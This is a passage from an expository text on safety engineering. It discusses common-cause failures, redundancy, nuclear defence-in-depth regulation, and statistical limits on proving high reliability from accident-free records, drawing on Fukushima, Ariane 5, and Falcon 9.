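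The **beta-factor model**, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, is the simplest way to allow for this. Beta (β) is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partners. If each cut-off fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If 10% of the cut-off failures are shared, then

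0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

The pair therefore fails on about 1 demand in 930. The owner might think of adding a third cut-off, but the same formula, with the second term cubed, shows how little it would help:

| Number of cut-offs | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 930 |
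| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 1,000 |

With a β of 10%, even a hundred cut-offs would fail together on 1 demand in 1,000. The owner would do better to make the two existing cut-offs less alike, for example by using switches with different seals and having different people test them on different days. Reducing β to 1% makes the pair more than five times as reliable.

The model can also allow for a shared cause that the analyst has never heard of, because analysts usually estimate β from records of similar equipment, by counting how often parts failed together for any reason. The gauge sticks 0.1 times a year, so with a β of 10% the tank would overflow about 0.000108 times a year. Adding the forgotten cut-offs to the original calculation gives almost the same result, 0.00011, but the analyst using β need not have thought of the technician. The close match comes from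 the choice of round numbers, but real records could well include a few forgotten switches.

Choosing β is difficult because shared failures are too rare to provide much data, and records from older equipment may not include the shared causes that matter for a new design.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers have long made redundant parts different from one another so that they are less likely to fail for the same reason. This matters more for software than for most equipment because identical programs contain identical mistakes. In June 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after launch.

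One solution is to have separate teams write programs from the same specification and use the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

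Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Given how often each program failed, two or more should have failed on the same input about 126 times by chance. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Several students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. Other programs contained different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so programs can fail together even when their errors are different.

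The experiment clearly showed that separate authors are not enough to guarantee independence. Supporters of the technique objected that the programmers were students, and that a professional project would have had stricter development rules. That objection is fair, but it applies only to the size of the effect, since nobody should assume that professional programs also fail together ten times as often as independence would predict.

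### What a backup brings with it

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines the use of redundancy to prove that a system is reliable. By multiplying the failure probabilities of two parts, engineers can claim a tiny figure for the pair without testing the pair itself. This helps because no laboratory could run a test long enough to confirm such a small figure. But the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and nobody has measured whether they do. To measure it, engineers would have to test the pair until both parts failed together, which would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

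Engineers assume that redundant parts fail independently, and aviation has several examples of that assumption being wrong. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted once the plane had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In another case, mechanics working on a Lockheed L-1011 refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the O-rings that stop leaks. The engines shared a fault because the same people had serviced them.

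In experiments that Downer reports, backups with different designs made systems safer than identical backups did, though not as safe as fully independent backups would have. His explanation is that engineers can make parts different only in the ways they think of. Two engines of different designs still fly through the same air, and a 20-pound swan will strain both if neither was designed for birds over 4 pounds.

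Downer also argues that redundancy makes a system more complex. A backup needs a switching system to detect that the main part has failed and to switch over, and the switching system can fail too. Engineers cannot solve this by duplicating the switching system, because they would then need another system to choose between the two. People who do the switching can also make mistakes. In 1989 one engine of a British Midland 737 failed, the pilots shut down the other one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

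An extra part can also damage the rest of the system when it fails. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The other two engines still worked, but the pilots had almost no way to steer, and more than 100 people died in the crash landing.

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how far this can go. It can fly on one engine, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft survives if no engine explodes and at least one keeps running. With two engines, the chance of losing it is

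1 − (0.99² − 0.09²) = 0.028

With four engines, it is

1 − (0.99⁴ − 0.09⁴) ≈ 0.039

The two extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all power, but they double the number that can explode. According to Downer, Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777, using very different probabilities.

These examples undermine the habit of multiplying failure probabilities and treating the result as proof. They do not show that backups are a bad idea, and Downer does not claim that they do. The 747 over the Indian Ocean had four engines because engines sometimes fail one at a time.

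### One flood, many layers

The 1999 flood at Le Blayais, the precursor of Fukushima, was a warning that one cause could get through several levels of a reactor's defences. Siu describes how the water got past the dike, ran through the openings for pipes and cables, burst a fire door and flooded important rooms. Two of the four reactors lost outside power. At Units 1 and 2, the flood disabled the pumps that protect the core from melting by putting water into the reactor after a large leak. It also disabled the pumps that spray the containment to keep its pressure down, which help if that protection fails. The flood cut off access to the site, so help would have been slow to arrive.

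No reactor had an accident that needed those pumps, and the cores were undamaged. The owner, Électricité de France, later raised the dike and sealed the openings.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi station off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, as the designers had intended. Fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needed power for cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the station, which was designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

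*Evaluation of Epistemic Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a thesis on the accident, states that flooding disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators, although analysts had assumed that the chance of several failing together was negligible. Two of the 12 were of a different, air-cooled design and were not damaged, but they could not supply power because the water had flooded their switchgear. The designers had used two kinds of generator but had put the electrical equipment for both where the same water could reach it.

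The flood also wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea and knocked out the batteries at Units 1 and 2. Operators there lost their lights and most of their instruments, which made symptom-based procedures very hard to follow. Siu notes that staff had to send messengers because communications were down.

By then the layers were also interfering with one another. Operators needed to vent radioactive gas to keep the containment from bursting, but they delayed this level 4 measure until they had confirmation that the level 5 measure, evacuating the people living nearby, was complete. Hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded in the buildings around them, and the damage and radiation held up the crews trying to restore cooling. Some of the hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through a shared vent pipe into the Unit 4 building, where the reactor held no fuel, and exploded there too.

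The tsunami was an underestimated hazard. The loss of so many layers at once is better described as overlooked, because the flood at Le Blayais had already shown much of the same pattern.

### The cores that outlasted the model

Fukushima also had strengths that the usual models left out. In a standard analysis of Peach Bottom, an American plant with reactors of a similar type, core damage starts one hour after the plant loses all its power, including its batteries. Siu puts the start of core damage at Fukushima at 19 hours for Unit 1, 52 hours for Unit 3 and 89 hours for Unit 2. The Unit 1 figure is disputed, and TEPCO, the plant's owner, has estimated that damage there began only about four hours after the earthquake. Even so, all three cores lasted longer than the model would suggest.

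The one-hour figure comes from assuming that the cooling systems stop working as soon as nobody can control them. At Unit 2, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam ran for almost three days without battery power to control it. Unit 3 still had working batteries for a time, so its situation did not quite match the one in the model.

Siu calls this "game over" modelling, because the analyst assumes that the accident can no longer be controlled after that point. This simplification is useful if the only aim is a cautious total. But it can make some scenarios look more important than they are, and it may discourage owners from planning and training for the hours that follow. It is also not always cautious, because operators who do not know that a system has failed may waste time trying to use it.

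### Portable pumps and generators

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an external event that cut off all alternating-current power and the normal way of removing heat at every reactor on the site at once. The plants could meet this order without predicting what the event would be. They bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and fitted connections for attaching them quickly. Under this programme, which the industry calls FLEX, a plant first relies on its installed equipment, then brings out the portable equipment, and then calls for outside help. National depots in Memphis and Phoenix can deliver more equipment within 24 hours.

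The connections matter as much as the pumps. At Fukushima, workers used fire engines to pump seawater into the reactors, but TEPCO later found that much of the water had flowed into other pipes and never reached the cores.

Portable equipment is less exposed to shared causes of failure than another generator in the same basement, because owners can store it elsewhere. But it is not completely independent, since an earthquake or flood can block the roads, and the people who have to connect the hoses may be hurt or looking for their families. Siu also notes that owners increasingly take credit for this equipment in their risk calculations. That is fair if the equipment really lowers the risk, but if an owner uses the lower figure to justify weakening another layer, less of the new protection is left for causes that nobody has listed.

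### Whether to require layers that the numbers do not call for

In 1999, four advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, called two views of defence in depth "structuralist" and "rationalist". Structuralists think regulators should require several layers whatever the calculated risk, because the calculation may be wrong. Rationalists think regulators should use probabilistic risk assessment to find where the risk and the uncertainty lie, and require extra layers only there.

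According to the original analysis, the fuel tank overflows 0.00001 times a year. A wall that holds 99 out of 100 spills would then prevent 0.0000099 escapes a year, and the owner might reasonably decide that this is not worth the money. But the forgotten cut-offs raise the true rate to 0.00011 overflows a year, so the wall would prevent about 0.00011 escapes a year, eleven times as many. A PRA does not count the benefit of stopping accidents that are missing from it, so it undervalues the layers that would help most with unlisted causes.

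Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, give a similar reason why the NRC and NASA require some systems to tolerate failures. Even conscientious testing cannot guarantee that a pump or valve will have a low failure probability, because somebody may skip a maintenance task or the part may face conditions its designers did not appreciate. They also advise decision-makers to ask which safeguards a PRA relied on to reach its target, since a very low risk figure may depend on equipment that can barely do the job.

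The rationalists have a good case too. Every layer costs money that could have reduced another risk, and Downer's examples show that a layer can cause accidents as well as prevent them. A rule requiring the same layers everywhere may also suit one kind of reactor but not another. Few people would ignore either PRA or the possibility that it is incomplete, so in practice the two sides mostly disagree about how much protection to require before considering the PRA results.

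Older American rules are closer to the structuralist view. They prescribe specific barriers for conventional reactors and apply the **single-failure criterion**, under which a safety system must still work if any one of its components fails. The NRC has been loosening this approach. Siu reports that in 2019 the commission told its staff to apply risk-informed principles where strict use of such criteria was not needed for adequate protection. The case concerned valves on a small reactor designed by NuScale.

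A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional for applicants, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 combines the two views. Plants must have defence in depth to compensate for uncertainties, including gaps in knowledge and the limits of models. The safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", to address the range of accident sequences other than design-basis accidents. Design-basis accidents have their own requirements.

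The eCFR also requires applicants to use a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic risk evaluation, together with other accepted engineering methods, to judge whether their defence in depth is adequate. This is somewhat circular, because defence in depth is meant to protect against gaps in that same analysis. The ban on relying on a single feature therefore matters, because it sets a minimum that applicants cannot remove by calculating a very low risk.

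The NRC kept the ban despite industry requests to drop it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, wanted the NRC to delete the whole section on defence in depth, or at least to reword it so that layers were only an example of what a plant might have. The NRC replied that an applicant could then propose a plant that prevented accidents but did nothing to limit their consequences, or the reverse. It did add the word "exclusively" to the ban, and pointed out that the rule is more flexible than the single-failure criterion because it does not require every safety system to survive the failure of a component.

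The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, wanted the ban to cover design-basis accidents too. The NRC refused, saying those accidents have a narrower purpose under the new rules. Another commenter asked the NRC to set up an expert group to look for unidentified accidents that could quickly breach a containment. The NRC said this was outside the scope of the rule, but noted that its advisory committee on reactor safeguards reviews new designs and can point out overlooked accident sequences.

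The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the ban reflects old assumptions about reactors. Some new designs have strong inherent safety, for example because the fuel can cool without pumps, and the institute thinks extra layers would make such a plant more complex without materially changing its risk. This is a serious objection, and it is consistent with Downer's warning about complexity. But the institute presumably means the calculated risk, and there is less reason to trust that figure for a new design with little operating experience than for an old one. The NRC does let applicants count inherent features if tests, analysis or experience show that they work.

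The older rules may soon move further towards the rationalist side. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed to let applicants replace prescriptive requirements with risk-informed alternatives and depart from the general design criteria without an exemption. The single-failure criterion is in the same appendix as those criteria. The proposal would also set numerical thresholds to separate events within the design basis from those beyond it, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks".

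The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order. A forum post, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), says the final version of the proposal is expected in December 2026. Thresholds of this kind can help engineers spend less effort on very rare events, but they apply only to events that somebody has already described.

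## What a record without accidents can show

If a plant runs for years without an accident, that is evidence that accidents there are uncommon, including accidents from causes that a risk calculation omits because nobody has listed them. But even a long record is weak evidence that accidents are very rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system faces n separate demands, each with the same probability p of failure, and never fails. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, the run would be surprising, so the run is evidence that p is not large. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

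(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. This **rule of three** also works for hours or years of operation.

Modest claims are easy to support under this rule. The owner of the fuel tank needs 300 successful tests of a cut-off to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100. But if the tank has gone ten years without overflowing, the upper limit is still three overflows in ten years. Confirming the calculated rate of one overflow in 100,000 years would take 300,000 tank-years without an overflow. The forgotten cut-offs cause an overflow only once in 10,000 years, so the owner would almost certainly see no overflow in ten years, with or without them.

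The space shuttle flew successfully 24 times before the Challenger accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight. NASA later estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, and at that risk, 24 successes in a row would happen about 12% of the time.

### A billion flight hours

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously. A thousand units would need about 340 years.

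The target is reasonable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They argue that engineers might well meet the target but could not know they had until the product had been used a great deal.

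Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, came to a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A test that ran until the first failure would last 1.14 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether debugging could shorten the testing time. Programmers normally run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and statistical models can extrapolate the improvement. By extending the trends from an experiment with six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be removed to make each program reliable enough. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, which leaves the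 rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. Flight controls take in about ten inputs a second, so testing them this way would save no time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The test equipment then becomes the weak point, because somebody has to trust that it simulates the right inputs and recognises every wrong answer.

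### An even chance of lasting as long again

Most people want to know how likely the system is to keep working, but an upper limit on the failure rate does not directly give that probability. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated it with Bayes' theorem, which combines the evidence with a prior, the belief held before seeing that evidence.

Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. If λ is constant, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They began with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ become less plausible, and the probability density for λ is

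t₀e^(−λt₀)

Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all values of λ gives

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is 1/2. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching another million.

The flat prior is pessimistic because it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe before a successful 1,000-hour test to give the system an even chance of surviving a million hours afterwards. In one of their examples, the engineer had to start out 45.8% confident that it would survive that long, so the test added just over four percentage points.

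### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

If the prior matters this much, assessors need a good one, but few can say how likely they think every possible failure rate is. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 80% confident that this system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands". In **conservative Bayesian inference**, assessors start from such a statement and, of all the priors that agree with it, use the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the method for systems that act on demand.

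The 80% example comes from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Before the system has run at all, the worst case is that it fails on exactly 1 in 100,000 demands if the claim is right, and on every demand if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the first demand is then

0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2

Now suppose the system handles 1,000 demands without an accident. A system that always failed could not have done this, so the worst case has to change. A failure probability barely above the claimed limit would add little risk. The most pessimistic value lies in between, at about 0.0011, which is bad enough to matter but would still allow 1,000 clean demands about 33.5% of the time. A system at the claimed limit would manage them 99% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is wrong falls from 0.2 to

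(0.2 × 0.335) / (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The chance of an accident on the next demand is therefore at most

0.922 × 0.00001 + 0.078 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.000095

or a little under 1 in 10,000. The same calculation for other records gives:

| Demands without an accident | Worst-case chance of an accident on the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
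| 10,000 | About 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 92,000 |

The early demands reduce the bound quickly, but no record, however long, can bring it below 1 in 100,000. The assessors did not say how their 80% probability was spread below that figure, so the method puts all of it at 1 in 100,000. To get a lower bound, they must also claim, for example, that there is some chance the system has no dangerous faults. A long enough clean record would then push the bound towards zero.

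The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for a system that must survive any given number of future demands, and stress that a prior can be cautious for one claim but not for another. An assessor who wants a bound for the next 1,000 demands therefore cannot simply reuse the worst prior for a single demand.

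In early service, doubt about the claim matters far more than the claimed figure. Ord and colleagues made the same point about flawed arguments. Proving a rate of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, with the same 80% confidence, would leave the first row of the table almost unchanged. Strigini (2025) suggests that analysts also prepare a backup claim. If they are 90% confident in a risk of 1 in 10 million, but a wrong claim could mean failure on 1 in 100 missions, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. If they can also show that the risk is no worse than 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

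### Extending service in steps

A regulator may not need confidence in a system's whole lifetime before letting the system start operating. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation an accident-free record can justify, so that each period of safe service helps justify the next.

In their main example, assessors are 90% confident that a system's design has no dangerous faults. It has run for a year without an accident, and they want to know the chance of five more years like it. If the design is faultless, that chance is 100%. If it is not, the worst case is a system with about a 69% chance of getting through one year, and so only an 11% chance of getting through six. The chance of five more clean years is then at least

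(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

A flat prior would have given 1/6. The difference comes from the initial 90% confidence, which guaranteed at least a 90% chance before the system had run at all. The further ahead assessors look, the more they depend on what they believed at the start. To be 95% confident that a future period as long as the past one will pass without accidents, they need to start out 82% confident that the design is faultless. For a period 100 times as long, they need to start out about 95% confident, so the record adds almost nothing.

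The five-year figure also depends on the fleet staying the same size. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, the fleet accumulates future operation faster, and the same record covers only about 1.45 years. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In another of their examples, the makers quadruple production after five years, and the period they can vouch for drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. Makers can avoid such drops by expanding gradually.

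*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to airliners. Flight tests cannot justify confidence in every flight that a successful type will ever make, but they may justify confidence in the first six months of service with a few aircraft. Those flights then help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. This is a sensible alternative to an impossible test of 340,000 years, although the earliest flights carry passengers while the evidence is still being collected. A single accident caused by the design would also disprove the claim that the design is faultless, and the calculation would have to start again from a weaker claim.

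### How far a driverless car must go

Road traffic in the United States kills roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a maker of automated cars would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) restates this as 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years.

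Prior evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. Bishop and colleagues quote a conservative Bayesian result, based partly on *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), that 69 million miles are enough if assessors start with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. The accident-free miles then only have to raise confidence that the cars meet the target from 90% to 95%. But few people outside the company would start out that confident in a new kind of car, and 69 million miles is still far more than a small test fleet can drive.

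A commercial fleet of 5,500 cars could cover 275 million miles in a year if each car drove 50,000 miles. By then, however, thousands of the cars would already be on public roads, and their maker would probably have updated the software several times.

Bishop and colleagues think their stepwise method suits driverless trucks in a mine or trains on a metro line, where the surroundings are simple and designers rarely change critical functions. It suits cars on public roads only in the early months. A large enough fleet will eventually have a fatal crash even if the cars are acceptably safe, and the method cannot be used to distinguish that crash from one that indicates a bad design.

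### What has to stay the same

All these calculations treat the past as a fair sample of the future. That is true only if the system and its conditions stay the same, the trials are independent, and people notice every failure.

Software makes the first condition hard to meet. An engineer who repairs a fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. Strictly, every update starts a new record. Assessors can still give the old record some weight if they can show that the change did no harm, but this requires separate evidence about the change.

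The first Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number the software could not handle. Ariane 4's path had never produced such a number, so its flights gave no evidence of how the software would handle one.

If the conditions are merely similar, old experience may still help a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. With 200 clean test scenarios in the new setting alone, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%. More would hardly help, because the limit depends mainly on the assessors' starting beliefs.

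Trials may not be independent even when nobody changes anything. A thousand tests of a cut-off during one dry week are weak evidence of how it will behave after a wet winter. A long run of successes might mean that conditions have been easy, rather than that failures are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if assessors allow for such dependence between trials and always assume the worst, further failure-free runs can eventually lower their confidence.

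Failures can also go unnoticed. An automated car may have a monitor that brakes when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether it would otherwise have crashed, often by simulating the scene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that give the number of a monitor's mistakes without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

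### What other evidence has to bear

Engineers reply, with good reason, that they judge an airliner or a reactor by design analysis, experience with similar systems and sometimes mathematical proof, as well as by its operating record. If the record can support a claimed failure rate of only one in 10,000 hours and the target is one in a billion hours, the other evidence has to account for the remaining factor of 100,000.

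Experience with similar systems is strong evidence when they really are similar. Holloway and Johnson would place very high confidence in a replacement that has the same components, functions and surroundings as the old system, if tests of the old system matched its later behaviour. Confidence drops as designers add new technology or new functions. Anti-lock brakes did everything ordinary brakes did and also kept the wheels from locking, but some critics argued that drivers would respond by braking later and harder. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that reactors are too few and too varied for their service record ever to test the reliability that engineers predict for them.

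A company can also point to its methods. Suppose it has used the same development process on n earlier projects and all met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini assume no prior opinion about how often the process succeeds, and put the chance that the next project will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is encouraging but leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the new system will miss its target. The earlier successes are also uncertain if nobody has run those systems long enough to check.

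Adding a second version of the software does not avoid the problem either, because nobody can test for long enough to show that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure.

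Proof is better suited to filling the gap, because it can support the belief that a piece of software has no faults of a certain kind, and a clean record is useful when combined with a starting belief like that. But somebody still has to estimate how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in service, either because the proof contains an error or because the model doesn't match the real system. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting those figures.

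Civil aviation has dealt with design faults in software by requiring good development practice, without asking for a failure probability. Some people justify this by saying that testing is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because following good practice does not guarantee the result. They would prefer assessors to state how confident they are. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

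Engineers can also design a plant so that no one system has to be as reliable. In the early 1990s, the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a simpler shutdown system that did not rely on software, and a review found that with this backup, 1 in 1,000 would be enough. The regulators accepted the lower claim based on the development process and a detailed analysis of the program. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing under realistic conditions also supported this claim.

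## What past failures teach about future ones

A clean record can put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail, but it reveals little about how the system might fail. An actual failure can reveal this. Investigators look for the cause, engineers fix it, and a company or regulator may then write a rule to protect other designs in the same way. Many failure modes that nobody had described became known this way.

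### A strut that broke at a fifth of its rated load

In June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up about two minutes after launch. The Falcon 9's first 18 flights had succeeded. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) describes the investigation. SpaceX's engineers concluded that a steel strut holding a bottle of high-pressure helium had probably snapped inside an oxygen tank, and that the escaping helium burst the tank. The strut should have held 10,000 pounds but broke under about 2,000, and photographs from before the flight showed no damage.

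SpaceX tested thousands of similar struts. Several failed far below their rating, and the steel's grain structure turned out to be faulty. The company stopped using these struts, decided to pull-test every replacement before installing it, and added audits of parts from outside suppliers. The audits have a wider scope than the strut tests because they could also catch defects in other parts, such as valves.

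A fix addresses only the cause that investigators identified, though. In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad after a helium bottle in the same kind of tank failed. This time oxygen had become trapped between the bottle's liner and its carbon wrapping, so a stronger strut would not have prevented the failure.

Software can make diagnosis harder still. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) describes an Airbus A320 whose crew had trouble lowering the landing gear in August 1988. The cockpit display showed several warnings about different systems, ending with one about smoke in the lavatory, although there was no fire there. At least one more incident followed that November, and the fix took another nine months.

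### How fast reliability grows

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how quickly this cycle reduced risk for the space shuttle and three families of uncrewed rocket. The early risk of losing a vehicle fitted the same kind of curve for all four:

p = p₀ × e^(−0.018x)

Here x is the flight number and p₀ is the initial risk, which ranged from 0.13 for the shuttle to 0.72 for Molniya and Soyuz. The risk halves about every 40 flights (ln 2 / 0.018). The researchers think the risk fell at similar rates because every programme tried to remove each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

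The curve describes only the early flights, when unknown and underappreciated risks made up most of the total. If the curve continued, the risk would fall about a thousandfold in 400 flights, far more than these rockets achieved. The known risks fell much more slowly, halving in about 116 flights for the shuttle and 770 for Molniya and Soyuz.

J. T. Duane had published a model of **reliability growth** in 1964 that allows for this slowing. Duane plotted the average time between failures of aircraft equipment against total running time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fell on a straight line. In symbols,

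θ = θ₀ × (T/T₀)^β

where θ is the average time between failures since the start, T is the total running time, and θ₀ is the average at an earlier time T₀. The slope β measures how fast the equipment improves. Because the average still includes the bad early days, the current time between failures is longer, at θ/(1 − β).

Suppose a new type of pump fails 10 times in its first 1,000 hours, or once every 100 hours on average. With a β of 0.45, the average time between failures over the first 10,000 hours is 100 × 10^0.45, or about 282 hours, and the expected time between failures at that point is 282/0.55, or about 512 hours. The pumps will have failed about 35 times by then.

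Everett and Dezfuli quote a US government handbook that puts β between 0.3 for a barely effective improvement programme and 0.6 for one close to the best anyone has achieved. They calculated 0.41 for the shuttle and 0.50 for two newer American rockets. The difference matters a great deal over a long period:

| β | Running time needed to halve the failure rate | Running time needed to cut it tenfold |
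|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times as long | About 2,150 times as long |
| 0.45 | 4.7 times as long | About 170 times as long |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times as long | About 46 times as long |

The model describes past improvement better than it predicts the future of one product. After the strut failure, Everett and Dezfuli used a similar curve to forecast that Falcon 9 would be about 95% reliable by its 40th flight, with only a 5% chance of reaching 99.4%. The rocket did much better, flying more than 300 missions after the launch pad explosion before its next failure in flight, in July 2024.

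An estimated failure probability can also fall without anyone fixing anything. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 first and second launches of new American rockets by experienced makers. For a hypothetical new rocket, they estimated a failure probability of about 1 in 7 on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten successful flights. The first success alone nearly halves the estimate, which is a lot to conclude from one flight. Ten successes by themselves would rule out only risks above about 1 in 4. Cross and Vesely also warn that a rocket with new technology may have failure modes that nobody has seen.

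### One large fault or a thousand small ones

Reliability growth slows because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. A **latent fault** is a weakness already in the system that has not yet caused a failure. Two systems can each fail once in 1,000 hours on average but have very different numbers of latent faults. The first might have one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure each hour, while the second has a thousand, each with a 1 in a million chance per hour.

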